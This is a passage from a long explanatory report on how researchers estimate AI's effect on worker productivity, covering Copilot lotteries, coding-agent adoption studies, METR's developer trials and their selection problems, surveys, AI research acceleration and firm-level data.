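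Cui and colleagues therefore weighted each week by the gap in adoption between the groups. This roughly halved the standard error at Microsoft, from 24.8 to 12.9 percent, and raised the estimate from 10.5 to 27.4 percent. If Copilot's effect was the same every week, weighting only makes the estimate more precise. If the effect changed over time, the weighted estimate mostly reflects the weeks around March 2023, when many of the invited developers had just started using Copilot. The effect in their first weeks may have been larger or smaller than usual, and the data are too noisy to show which.

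### Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer

Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, began its trial in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia and gave 61 percent of them access. Adoption in that group rose quickly and levelled off at just over 60 percent. The control group got access in December. The estimated gain in pull requests was 17.9 percent, with a standard error of 18.7. Before the trial, Accenture's developers completed 0.13 pull requests a week, against 0.86 at Microsoft. The rate was lower partly because each change goes into a client's live system and has to pass several reviews. At that rate, a 17.9 percent gain means roughly one extra pull request per developer every ten months.

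The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, invited all of its 3,054 developers over about six weeks in the autumn of 2023, choosing at random which teams went first. This was a staggered rollout like those in the previous section, except that a team's start date could not depend on its prospects. But the teams differed in access for six weeks at most, so the estimated gain of 54 percent had a standard error of 43.

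To combine the trials, Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by one over the square of its standard error:

| Trial | Unweighted weeks | Weighted weeks | Share of pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10.5% (24.8) | 27.4% (12.9) | 64% |
| Accenture | 16.0% (21.3) | 17.9% (18.7) | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54.0% (42.6) | 54.0% (42.6) | 6% |
| Pooled | 18.7% (15.1) | 26.1% (10.3) | 100% |

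Standard errors are in brackets, and the shares are calculated from those in the weighted column. The study covers three experiments with 4,867 developers, but about 62 percent of those developers worked for the manufacturer, which contributes 6 percent of the pooled estimate. The 26 percent estimate is mainly Microsoft's result, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent. The trials therefore give decent evidence that Copilot helped, but they don't measure the size of the effect precisely.

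Accenture started a fourth trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42 percent of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. They excluded the trial from the main result because they had no record of who in the control group was using Copilot before October 2023. That is a fair reason, and they report the trial in an appendix. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21 percent.

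### Who gained 26 percent

The Microsoft estimate describes developers who used Copilot at that time only because of the emails. It leaves out the ten people in the control group who got Copilot before April 2023 anyway. It also leaves out most of the invited developers, who had not signed up when the trial ended, though many did later.

Cui and colleagues point out that selection could make the local average treatment effect higher or lower than the average effect. It would be higher if the people who respond to such emails are junior developers who still read everything in their inbox, and juniors gain most. It would probably be lower if they are people who write little code and have time for email. By the end of the records, 82 percent of developers with short tenure at Microsoft had adopted the tool, compared with 72 percent of the others. The newer developers' estimated gains were also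 larger, at 27 to 39 percent depending on the measure, compared with 8 to 13 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers looked for selection by running a difference-in-differences analysis on the same developers. If parallel trends holds, it estimates the effect on everyone who adopted, whatever the reason:

| Company | Lottery as instrument | Difference-in-differences |
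|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% (12.9) | 7.6% (2.5) |
| Accenture | 17.9% (18.7) | 52.7% (9.5) |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 54.0% (42.6) | 1.7% (2.5) |

Cui and colleagues infer that the direction of selection may differ between companies, but these numbers are weak evidence for that. The interval for the lottery estimate at Microsoft runs from about 2 to 53 percent, which includes 7.6 percent. At Accenture, using a statistical model designed for counts lowers the difference-in-differences estimate from 52.7 to 22.5 percent, close to the lottery estimate.

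The pooled intention-to-treat effect for Microsoft and the second Accenture trial was 4.7 percent, with a standard error of 3.6. It would be larger now because many more people accept the offer.

### Training, managers and the exclusion restriction

Microsoft invited developers by email. Accenture's invitation came with an online training session, and Accenture asked managers to encourage their teams to use Copilot. If the training or the encouragement raised output without the developer using Copilot, the exclusion restriction fails, as it seems to have done with the rice training.

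In the first 21 weeks, Accenture developers invited to use Copilot completed 9.4 percent more pull requests. The published effect on those who adopted it because they were invited was 18.7 percent, so the invitation raised average adoption by about 50 percentage points. If the managers' attention alone had made every invited developer 3 percent more productive, Copilot's effect on these adopters would be (9.4 − 3) / 0.50, or about 13 percent instead of 19.

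The problem seems to have been smaller than in Bangladesh. The session covered what Copilot is, how to install it and how to use it, which is little use to someone without Copilot, whereas a rice farmer can use advice on drainage under any method. A strong direct effect should also have made Accenture's estimate higher than Microsoft's. It was lower, though both estimates are too noisy to settle the matter.

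One result does look suspicious. The invited group at Accenture built their code, meaning they turned it into a program that runs, 56 percent more often than the control group, and a smaller share of the builds succeeded. If Copilot caused the whole increase, it more than doubled the number of builds by those who adopted it. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and then built the program to see whether they worked. But developers may also have experimented more because their managers wanted to see a new tool in use. Jones argues that instruments often affect people whose adoption they don't change, which distorts the estimate for the people whose adoption they do change. Here the first group would be developers who sat through the training, felt their manager's interest and never used Copilot. Accenture could have measured the effect of the training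 and encouragement by giving both to a random third group without the tool.

The encouragement also affected who adopted. Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers used Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers, while Microsoft developers who expected to benefit had more room to opt in. Such selection on gains could explain Microsoft's higher estimate even if Copilot was equally good at both companies.

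### An office assistant in 66 firms

Microsoft also ran a much larger lottery for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its email, meeting and word-processing programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers in 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random subset of participants in each firm got a licence. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

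Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of about 11.7. The standard error was 0.2 hours, so this result is far more precise than those for coding. The study also reports that regular users, who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. The two savings imply that the lottery raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.

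The 3.6 hours depends on where the researchers drew the line between users and non-users, but the 1.3 hours per licensed worker does not. Over 90 percent of the workers with a licence used the assistant at least once. The formula assumes that it saved no time for those who used it in fewer than half of the weeks, and credits any time they did save to the regular users. Suppose 100 workers have licences, of whom 36 are regular users saving 3 hours each, 54 are occasional users saving 0.4 hours each, and 10 never use it. Together they save 129.6 hours, or about 1.3 each, which matches the study. Dividing by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours for each regular user, although the regular users in this example saved 3.

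Microsoft's marketing team recruited firms interested in being early adopters, and each firm picked its own participants, so the lottery also didn't decide who took part. Even among these firms, the average worker with a licence used the assistant in 6 percent of weeks at one and 75 percent at another. A worker's firm explained 26 percent of the variation in use, while industry explained less than 5 percent. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management made the difference but have no data on either. The lottery turned few people into regular users at firms with low use, so the 3.6 hours mostly describes firms where use was high.

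The trial measured how people spent their time but not how much they produced. Workers replied to about as many emails as before and spent as long in meetings. Regular users gained nearly four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, but the study doesn't show how they used that time.

### Who takes up a coding agent

By 2025 Microsoft could hardly assign coding tools by lottery again. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) explains that taking Copilot away from random engineers would disrupt their work and drive them to other tools. Such an experiment would also measure the harm of losing a tool engineers have built habits around, which may differ from the benefit of getting it. A company can still randomise access to a new feature or model, but that measures only the improvement over the previous one.

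Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, therefore relied on what engineers chose to do. They tracked the use of two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, from early January 2026, when use took off inside Microsoft. An engineer types a request into a text window, and the agent edits files and runs commands. Microsoft's engineers had already used the older Copilot in their code editors for years.

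The researchers studied adoption among software engineers who had no access to Claude Code and had not yet tried Copilot CLI. They modelled each engineer's chance of first opening Copilot CLI in each week until the end of April. Engineers who had created two or more pull requests a week in the autumn had 34 percent higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. Having used the older Copilot on more than 60 days was associated with 83 percent higher odds.

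Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI was a stronger predictor of whether an engineer tried it. The odds were 216 percent higher where over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it than where none had. If 2 percent of engineers in groups with no recent users tried it in a given week, about 6 percent would in groups where over a quarter had used it. The researchers can't tell whether people copied their colleagues or whether similar people work near one another.

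Either explanation makes the gains harder to estimate. If a whole group starts using the agent while preparing a big release, the group's output may rise that spring with or without AI.

The kind of developer who adopted early also changed between the two studies. In 2022 Microsoft's junior developers were somewhat more likely than senior ones to take up Copilot. In 2026 the odds of trying Copilot CLI were 13 to 14 percent lower for junior engineers than for mid-level ones, and about 22 percent higher for one senior grade. Some engineers told the researchers that agents suit people who can break a task into pieces and judge the results. So even within one company, a correction for selection based on one AI tool might adjust the estimate for the next tool in the wrong direction.

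### Forecasting the adopters' output

Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated what the adopters would have merged without the agents by a method called synthetic control. It builds a stand-in for the adopters from people who did not adopt. They took engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January, and sorted a sample of engineers who never used one into ten random groups. Then they fitted a model to 461 days of records from before the rollout. In simplified form it is:

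adopters' output on a day = baseline + w₁ × output of group 1 + … + w₁₀ × output of group 10

Output means merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers fit the weights w to match the adopters' output before the rollout as closely as possible. They then put the ten groups' actual output after the rollout into the formula to predict the adopters' output. The estimated effect is the adopters' actual output minus this prediction.

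Difference-in-differences would have assumed that, without the agents, both groups change by the same amount. Suppose the adopters merge 15 pull requests a month and the others 10, and that in the past, whenever the others gained 2, the adopters gained 3. After the rollout, the others rise to 12 and the adopters to 21. The difference-in-differences estimate of the agents' effect is 6 − 2 = 4 pull requests a month. Synthetic control predicts that the adopters would have reached 15 + 3 = 18 without the agents, so its estimate is 3.

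The gain was 24.0 percent over 115 days, with a 95 percent interval from 14.5 to 33.7. It was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gain from Cursor in open-source projects, by contrast, had disappeared by the third month.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, when there should have been no effect. The estimated effect was −1.1 percent, with an interval from −10.6 to +8.6. If the future adopters had already been pulling ahead of their colleagues in the autumn, the test would probably have shown a false gain.

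The test is useful but covers only the autumn. Some engineers may have tried an agent in January because they were starting a project that would need a lot of code. Their output would then have risen in the spring even without the agent, and no test on October's data could detect that. The interval is also wide enough that a drift of several points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

The choice of comparison group may add to the bias. It contains only engineers who never used either agent, and an engineer who wrote a lot of code that spring had more occasions to try one. Leaving out everyone who tried one later may leave a group with more than its share of people who went on leave or moved to other work. The group's output would then fall, which would lower the prediction for the adopters and inflate the agents' estimated effect. In a typical synthetic control, the researcher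 can give more weight to the comparison units that most resemble the adopters. The ten groups can't correct the bias this way because they are random samples of the same people, so they all resemble the average non-adopter.

### The same engineer in different weeks

The second method leaves out non-adopters. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's output in weeks with an agent to the same engineer's output in weeks without one, using fixed effects for engineers and for weeks. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50 percent more when they used it on five or more.

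An engineer's workload changes from week to week. An engineer with six small bugs to fix may hand them to an agent and merge six pull requests. The next week she may spend five days working out why a system fails under heavy load, have little use for the agent and merge nothing. Comparing the two weeks would show a large gain even if the agent saved her no time. The researchers acknowledge that weeks of heavy use may contain lighter tasks and describe this result as an association.

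Attendance is another problem, because the researchers did not adjust for hours worked. Someone who is away from Monday to Wednesday can't use an agent on five days that week and will probably merge less.

Heilman and colleagues had studied the older Copilot among 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They counted interactions with Copilot, not days of use, and controlled for the time each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers that week. For the same amount of that time, engineers completed 21 percent more pull requests in weeks of light use than in weeks without Copilot, 39 percent more in weeks of moderate use and 41 percent more in weeks of heavy use. These estimates cover only the extra work completed in the same working time, so they leave out any hours saved if Copilot lets someone finish early and stop coding.

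They also ran two placebo tests of a different kind. The first replaced use of the coding tool with use of the AI assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs. If engineers use more AI of every kind in productive weeks, use of the office assistant should also predict pull requests, but it hardly did. The second kept the engineer's own Copilot use but replaced the outcome with teammates' pull requests. A deadline that affects the whole team should raise both the engineer's Copilot use and teammates' pull requests. Teammates' output differed by only 1 to 2 percent, compared with 21 to 41 percent for the engineer's own.

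These tests make a general burst of energy or a team deadline unlikely explanations. They don't address the choice of tasks, because an engineer with a week of routine coding has a reason to use Copilot but no reason to open the assistant in Word. Heilman and colleagues checked whether the gain came from small changes or from edits to documentation and settings. It was largest for changes touching seven or more files, and it grew when they excluded documentation and settings, so trivial edits don't explain it. But a large change can still be easy, such as renaming something in forty files, and people often hand this sort of work to AI. The researchers say only a randomised experiment could settle the question.

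The engineers may also have used AI in their weeks without Copilot, because the usage records left out its command-line version and tools from other companies. If they did, the comparison probably understates AI's effect.

### The researchers' employer

All three researchers behind the 2026 study of agents work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this and say that they faced no explicit pressure, but that their position may have shaped their questions and interpretation. Outsiders would struggle to check the analysis because it relies on internal usage logs.

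The conflict of interest matters most where the study compares products. Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, those with Copilot CLI merged 25 percent more in weeks when they used it, and those with Claude Code 11 percent more. Each figure comes from comparing engineers with themselves, but the gap between the figures may also reflect differences between the two groups. Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, who may have had different work to do. Fixed effects remove differences in how much the two groups normally produce, but not differences in how much an agent can help them. The researchers suggest that engineers may use the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits the way Microsoft works, and neither explanation would make it the better tool for another company.

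### Why 26 and 24 don't confirm each other

| | Lotteries, 2022–2023 | Free choice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Autocomplete | Agents that carry out whole tasks |
| Compared with | Mostly no coding assistant | The older Copilot, already in use |
| Whose gain | Developers who adopted because of an invitation | Active engineers who adopted in one week of January |
| Estimate | 26% | 24% |
| 95% interval | 6% to 46% | 14.5% to 33.7% |

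The two estimates measure different steps, first adding the older Copilot and then adding an agent. If both were right and applied to the same people, an engineer with both tools would complete 56 percent more pull requests than one with neither (1.26 × 1.24 = 1.56). If both estimates had measured the same step, the total would be about 25 percent.

The match also depends on which figures one compares. The lotteries give a gain of 19 percent if the weeks are unweighted, and 21 percent if the weighted figures include the abandoned trial. In 2026, the gain was 11 percent for one agent and 25 percent for the other in any week of use, and 50 percent in the weeks of heaviest use. Given this range, it isn't surprising that two of the figures are close.

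A fair test of free-choice methods compares them with a lottery for the same tool, developers and months. Microsoft's first trial comes closest, because Cui and colleagues analyzed its records both ways. The lottery analysis found a gain of 27 percent, while following adopters over time found 8 percent. Chance may have made the lottery's figure too high, or the people who adopted without being prompted may have gained less. Adopters' output might also have fallen behind without Copilot, which would make 8 percent too low. The trial was too small, and take-up too slow, to distinguish between these explanations.

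## METR's trials: when developers refuse to work without AI

Microsoft ended its Copilot lottery early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later had a more serious version of this problem. It completed a trial in early 2025 in which programmers might have to work without AI. Some programmers refused to join the next such trial, which began that August, and their refusals made its results unreliable.

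### Sixteen developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR paid them $150 an hour.

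Each developer did both kinds of task, so differences in skill largely cancel out, as they do with fixed effects. The developers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting the same work into more pull requests wouldn't have made a developer with AI seem more productive, as it can in a study that counts pull requests.

The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw difference was 34 percent, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for that.

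The 19 percent slowdown is an intention-to-treat effect, because developers with permission to use AI could still do without it. In the screen recordings the researchers checked, developers used no AI in about 16 percent of the tasks where they could, and there were 3 cases of unpermitted AI use in 54 recordings. If those recordings are typical, permission changed whether developers used AI in about 78 percent of tasks, and the slowdown on those tasks was about 24 percent (19 / 0.78).

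The recordings also show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, which suggests that experts in a large, old project had little to gain from the AI of that period. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to apply the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

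### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 percent, which was off by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI makes, which is harder to estimate because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

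### Fifty-seven developers from August 2025

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's repeat of the experiment with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. Together they supplied over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR paid them $50 an hour.

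| | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reports the later results as a "speedup of −18%" and a speedup of −4%. The minus sign means tasks took less time, not that developers slowed down. A developer who needs 18 percent less time per task can finish about 22 percent more tasks an hour, since 1 / 0.82 is 1.22.

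Both of the later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, was right to object to posts announcing an 18 percent productivity boost, because that figure comes from ten people and METR itself doesn't trust it. The swing from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster reflects both better AI and a change in who took part, since six of the original developers were missing.

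### How selection got into a randomised trial

Random assignment makes the AI and no-AI tasks comparable, but only among the tasks that developers submit. It can't correct for developers who don't take part or tasks that participants hold back.

More and more developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. These developers had the highest hopes for AI. If their hopes were justified, the trial has selection on gains in reverse, because the people who gain most from the technology are missing from the data.

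Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Nobody knows what share of tasks they withheld. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Some selection happened after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Unlike selection before assignment, this makes the two groups of tasks differ. Suppose that eight tasks in ten take 2 hours by hand, the other two take 10 hours, and AI halves the time for each. The average is 3.6 hours without AI and 1.8 with it, a saving of 50 percent. If developers abandon the two long tasks whenever they can't use AI, the no-AI average falls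 to 2 hours and the saving appears to be 10 percent. METR's method can correct some of this bias because it adjusts for how long the developer expected each task to take by hand. It can't correct for tasks that turned out to be unexpectedly hard and that developers then dropped.

The lower pay probably contributed to the refusals. METR thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI, but a developer who would put up with tedious work for $150 an hour may not do so for $50. Since METR changed the pay and the AI tools at the same time, nobody can separate their effects.

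Developers had also begun to use agents, which work on their own for a while, and this made task time hard to record. A developer might spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, do something else for an hour while it works, and then spend 20 minutes checking the output. The task took 30 minutes of the developer's time but 90 minutes by the clock, and the trial's result depends on which figure the developer recorded.

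### A likely lower bound

The missing developers and tasks probably have larger gains from AI than those in the data, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. It also calls the data very weak evidence of how much the gain had grown since early 2025.

Suppose developers submit 70 percent of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and AI saves 4 percent of the time on it. Nobody knows what AI would save on the withheld 30 percent. If the answer is somewhere between 0 and 80 percent, the average saving on all the work has a lowest and a highest possible value:

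lowest = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 percent

highest = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 80 = 26.8 percent

So the average saving lies between about 3 and 27 percent. Heckman's correction would give a single number, but only by modelling why developers withheld the tasks. The range doesn't require such a model. It is 24 points wide because developers withheld 30 percent of their work and the possible saving on that work spans 80 points. More data on the submitted tasks wouldn't narrow the range, but persuading developers to submit more of their tasks would. If they submitted 90 percent of their work, the range would run from 3.6 to 11.6 percent.

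METR also assumes that AI saves at least as much time on withheld tasks as on submitted ones. Under that assumption, the lowest possible average saving rises from 2.8 to 4 percent, which is the saving measured on submitted tasks.

This is plausible, but it assumes developers know where AI helps them, and in early 2025 they expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. If AI made the withheld tasks take 20 percent longer, the average saving would be 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2 percent, or about 3 percent more time. Chance widens the range as well, since the interval for the new developers runs from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. If the effect on the submitted work falls within that interval, and AI again saves between 0 and 80 percent on the rest, the overall effect ranges from 6 percent more time to 35 percent less.

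METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users, whose gains matter most for forecasting AI's effects.

### Do developers know where AI helps?

METR published its data, so other people can test part of the argument. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled all the developers and estimated that AI cut task time by 6 percent. It estimated a 12 percent cut on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest.

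This gives METR's assumption some support, since it suggests that developers can roughly rank tasks by how much AI will help, even if they overestimate the amount. But TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose a cutoff that produced a large difference, and didn't calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

Savings also varied between developers, and the highest estimate for any one person was 25 percent. TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection and got an overall saving of 20 percent. The adjustment assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains in the data. In effect, it averages the estimate for the whole sample with the estimate for the single developer whom AI seemed to help most. TFD says that these choices deliberately favour large savings and that 20 percent is not a best guess.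 The figure falls within the range of 3 to 27 percent in the invented case above.

### Time saved and value gained

Exact timings of every task wouldn't settle how much more productive AI makes people, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) illustrates this with a programmer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the programmer still spends half the day on each kind of work, they write four documents and eight pull requests.

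There are three ways to measure the gain. The old day's work took 8 hours without AI and takes 6 with it, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between these two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, a gain of 41 percent.

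The three figures spread out as AI gets better at one kind of task. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, with the same formula for value, the results are:

| What the researcher measures | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value of the day's work | +41% | +124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | +50% | +200% |

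The order holds if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The early 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that they know this.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Developers may have withheld some of these tasks from the later trial. Using AI for a task that takes 2 hours with it and 20 by hand saves 18 hours only if the developer would otherwise have done the task by hand. If not, the gain is the value of the finished task minus the value of the two hours spent on it. So the upper end of a range like 3 to 27 percent may be accurate for time but too high for value.

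### Asking 349 people

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and tried to measure value separately from speed. In one question, it asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The median reported gain in speed was larger, at threefold, which fits the idea that people use AI for extra work of lower value.

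There are several reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who answer a long survey about AI may have unusual views of it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in early 2025. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

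Looking back, respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is about the gain in speed that METR's developers believed they were getting at the time, when timing showed that they were working more slowly. The respondents were different people doing different work, and some may really have gained, but the agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either was right. The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of salary to keep AI for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence too, partly because it had an AI model guess people's salaries.

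### Redesigning the experiment

Giving every participant the same task prevents them from withholding the tasks that AI would help with most. People can still refuse to work without AI, so METR tried a design in which everyone has it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, meaning that it gives an existing model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

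That number compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure what AI adds for a person working without it. It also comes from one task with an easily measured result. Hua objects that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their real work, and found no clear gain from Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 in developers' own projects. The two results don't conflict, since the comparisons used different older models and Hua measured merged pull requests, but they show how much the measured gain can depend on the task.

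*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an online essay, recommends comparing successive models but warns that this will tend to exaggerate the gain, because AI companies train new models on the same kind of clearly defined, easily checked tasks that suit an experiment. It also warns that the tasks that matter change with each model, because engineers stop doing by hand what the last model automated. Another suggestion is to time people using AI on old tasks that researchers have already timed people doing without it. But there are few such tasks, and current AI can do many of them with no human help.

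METR also proposes a short, intensive trial with higher pay. This would reduce both the refusals and the withheld tasks, since many people who won't give up AI for months might do so for a few days at a good rate. METR could also randomly offer developers different rates. If the estimated time saving rose with pay, that would suggest selection had been hiding some of AI's effect. A short trial would still miss gains that take time to appear, and developers who have used agents for a year may be out of practice without them.

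METR could also randomise whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. But a complete ban is harder to accept than a ban on half of one's tasks, so even more of AI's keenest users would stay away, as METR recognises. The design is also much less precise, because it compares different developers, whose speeds vary, instead of comparing each developer's own tasks with and without AI. If developers typically differ by 50 percent in how long they take over similar work, a trial with 57 developers in two groups would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, or a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 points either way.

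Of these three, the short, well-paid trial looks best for measuring AI against no AI, because it reduces both refusal and withholding while still comparing each developer's work with and without AI. But it will get more expensive as AI improves, since the work done by hand takes so much longer.

Researchers can also use records of real work, without a control group. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three AI models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, a method that METR's Amy Deng had developed on 5,305 records of METR staff using Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2025, the work merged on 2 percent of the contributors' working days would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. A year later, the share was 8 percent. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper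 bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

### From faster coding to faster AI research

METR began these trials partly to learn how much AI speeds up AI development. If better models make researchers faster, and faster researchers build better models sooner, progress could accelerate until safety work can't keep up. A company or government that wants to notice this early needs to measure the speedup, and faster coding doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

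METR (2026) gives a formula for getting from one to the other:

research gain = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding. σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work, such as thinking up experiments. Suppose a researcher spent half the time coding and AI makes it three times as fast. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of the work (σ = 0.5), research becomes 1.6 times as productive. If it's a good substitute (σ = 2), research becomes 2 times as productive. A large error in g, like the one developers made in early 2025, would directly distort this estimate.

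*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace, while METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, saying that the survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its question framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own gains (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

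METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

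The 80 percent figure depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI's help, which nobody can observe. METR could draw on staff interviews, computing records and internal test results. Outsiders have much less evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

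## AI adoption across whole firms: what surveys, registers and platform records show

Firms don't necessarily grow when their programmers finish tasks sooner. The 718 software firms Chen and Stratton studied wrote far more code with AI agents but employed about as many people as before. Measuring AI's effect on firms in general requires data on thousands of them, from official surveys, payroll registers and the records of companies that sell them services. Nobody assigns AI at random on that scale, so researchers have to work out how adopters differed from other firms before they adopted it.

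In *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023), Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues traced employment back to 1978 at the workplaces of US firms that told a Census Bureau survey they had used a technology such as AI or robots in 2016–2018. Among workplaces that opened between 1977 and 1984, those of robot users started out 24.3 percent larger than other firms', and by the 1990s their employment had grown 11.1 percent more. Workplaces of AI users had also been larger and faster-growing for decades. AI use took off only around 2016–2018, so it can't have caused these earlier differences.

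The adopters also did not pull further ahead as the technologies spread. Robot users' lead in yearly employment growth fell from 0.8 percentage points in 1978–1998 to 0.4 in 1999–2018. An economist who had data from only the second period would see adopters growing faster and might credit the robots, but the full record points to a small or negative effect on employment. Because the survey didn't record when each firm adopted, the researchers could compare only long periods, not the years right before and after adoption.

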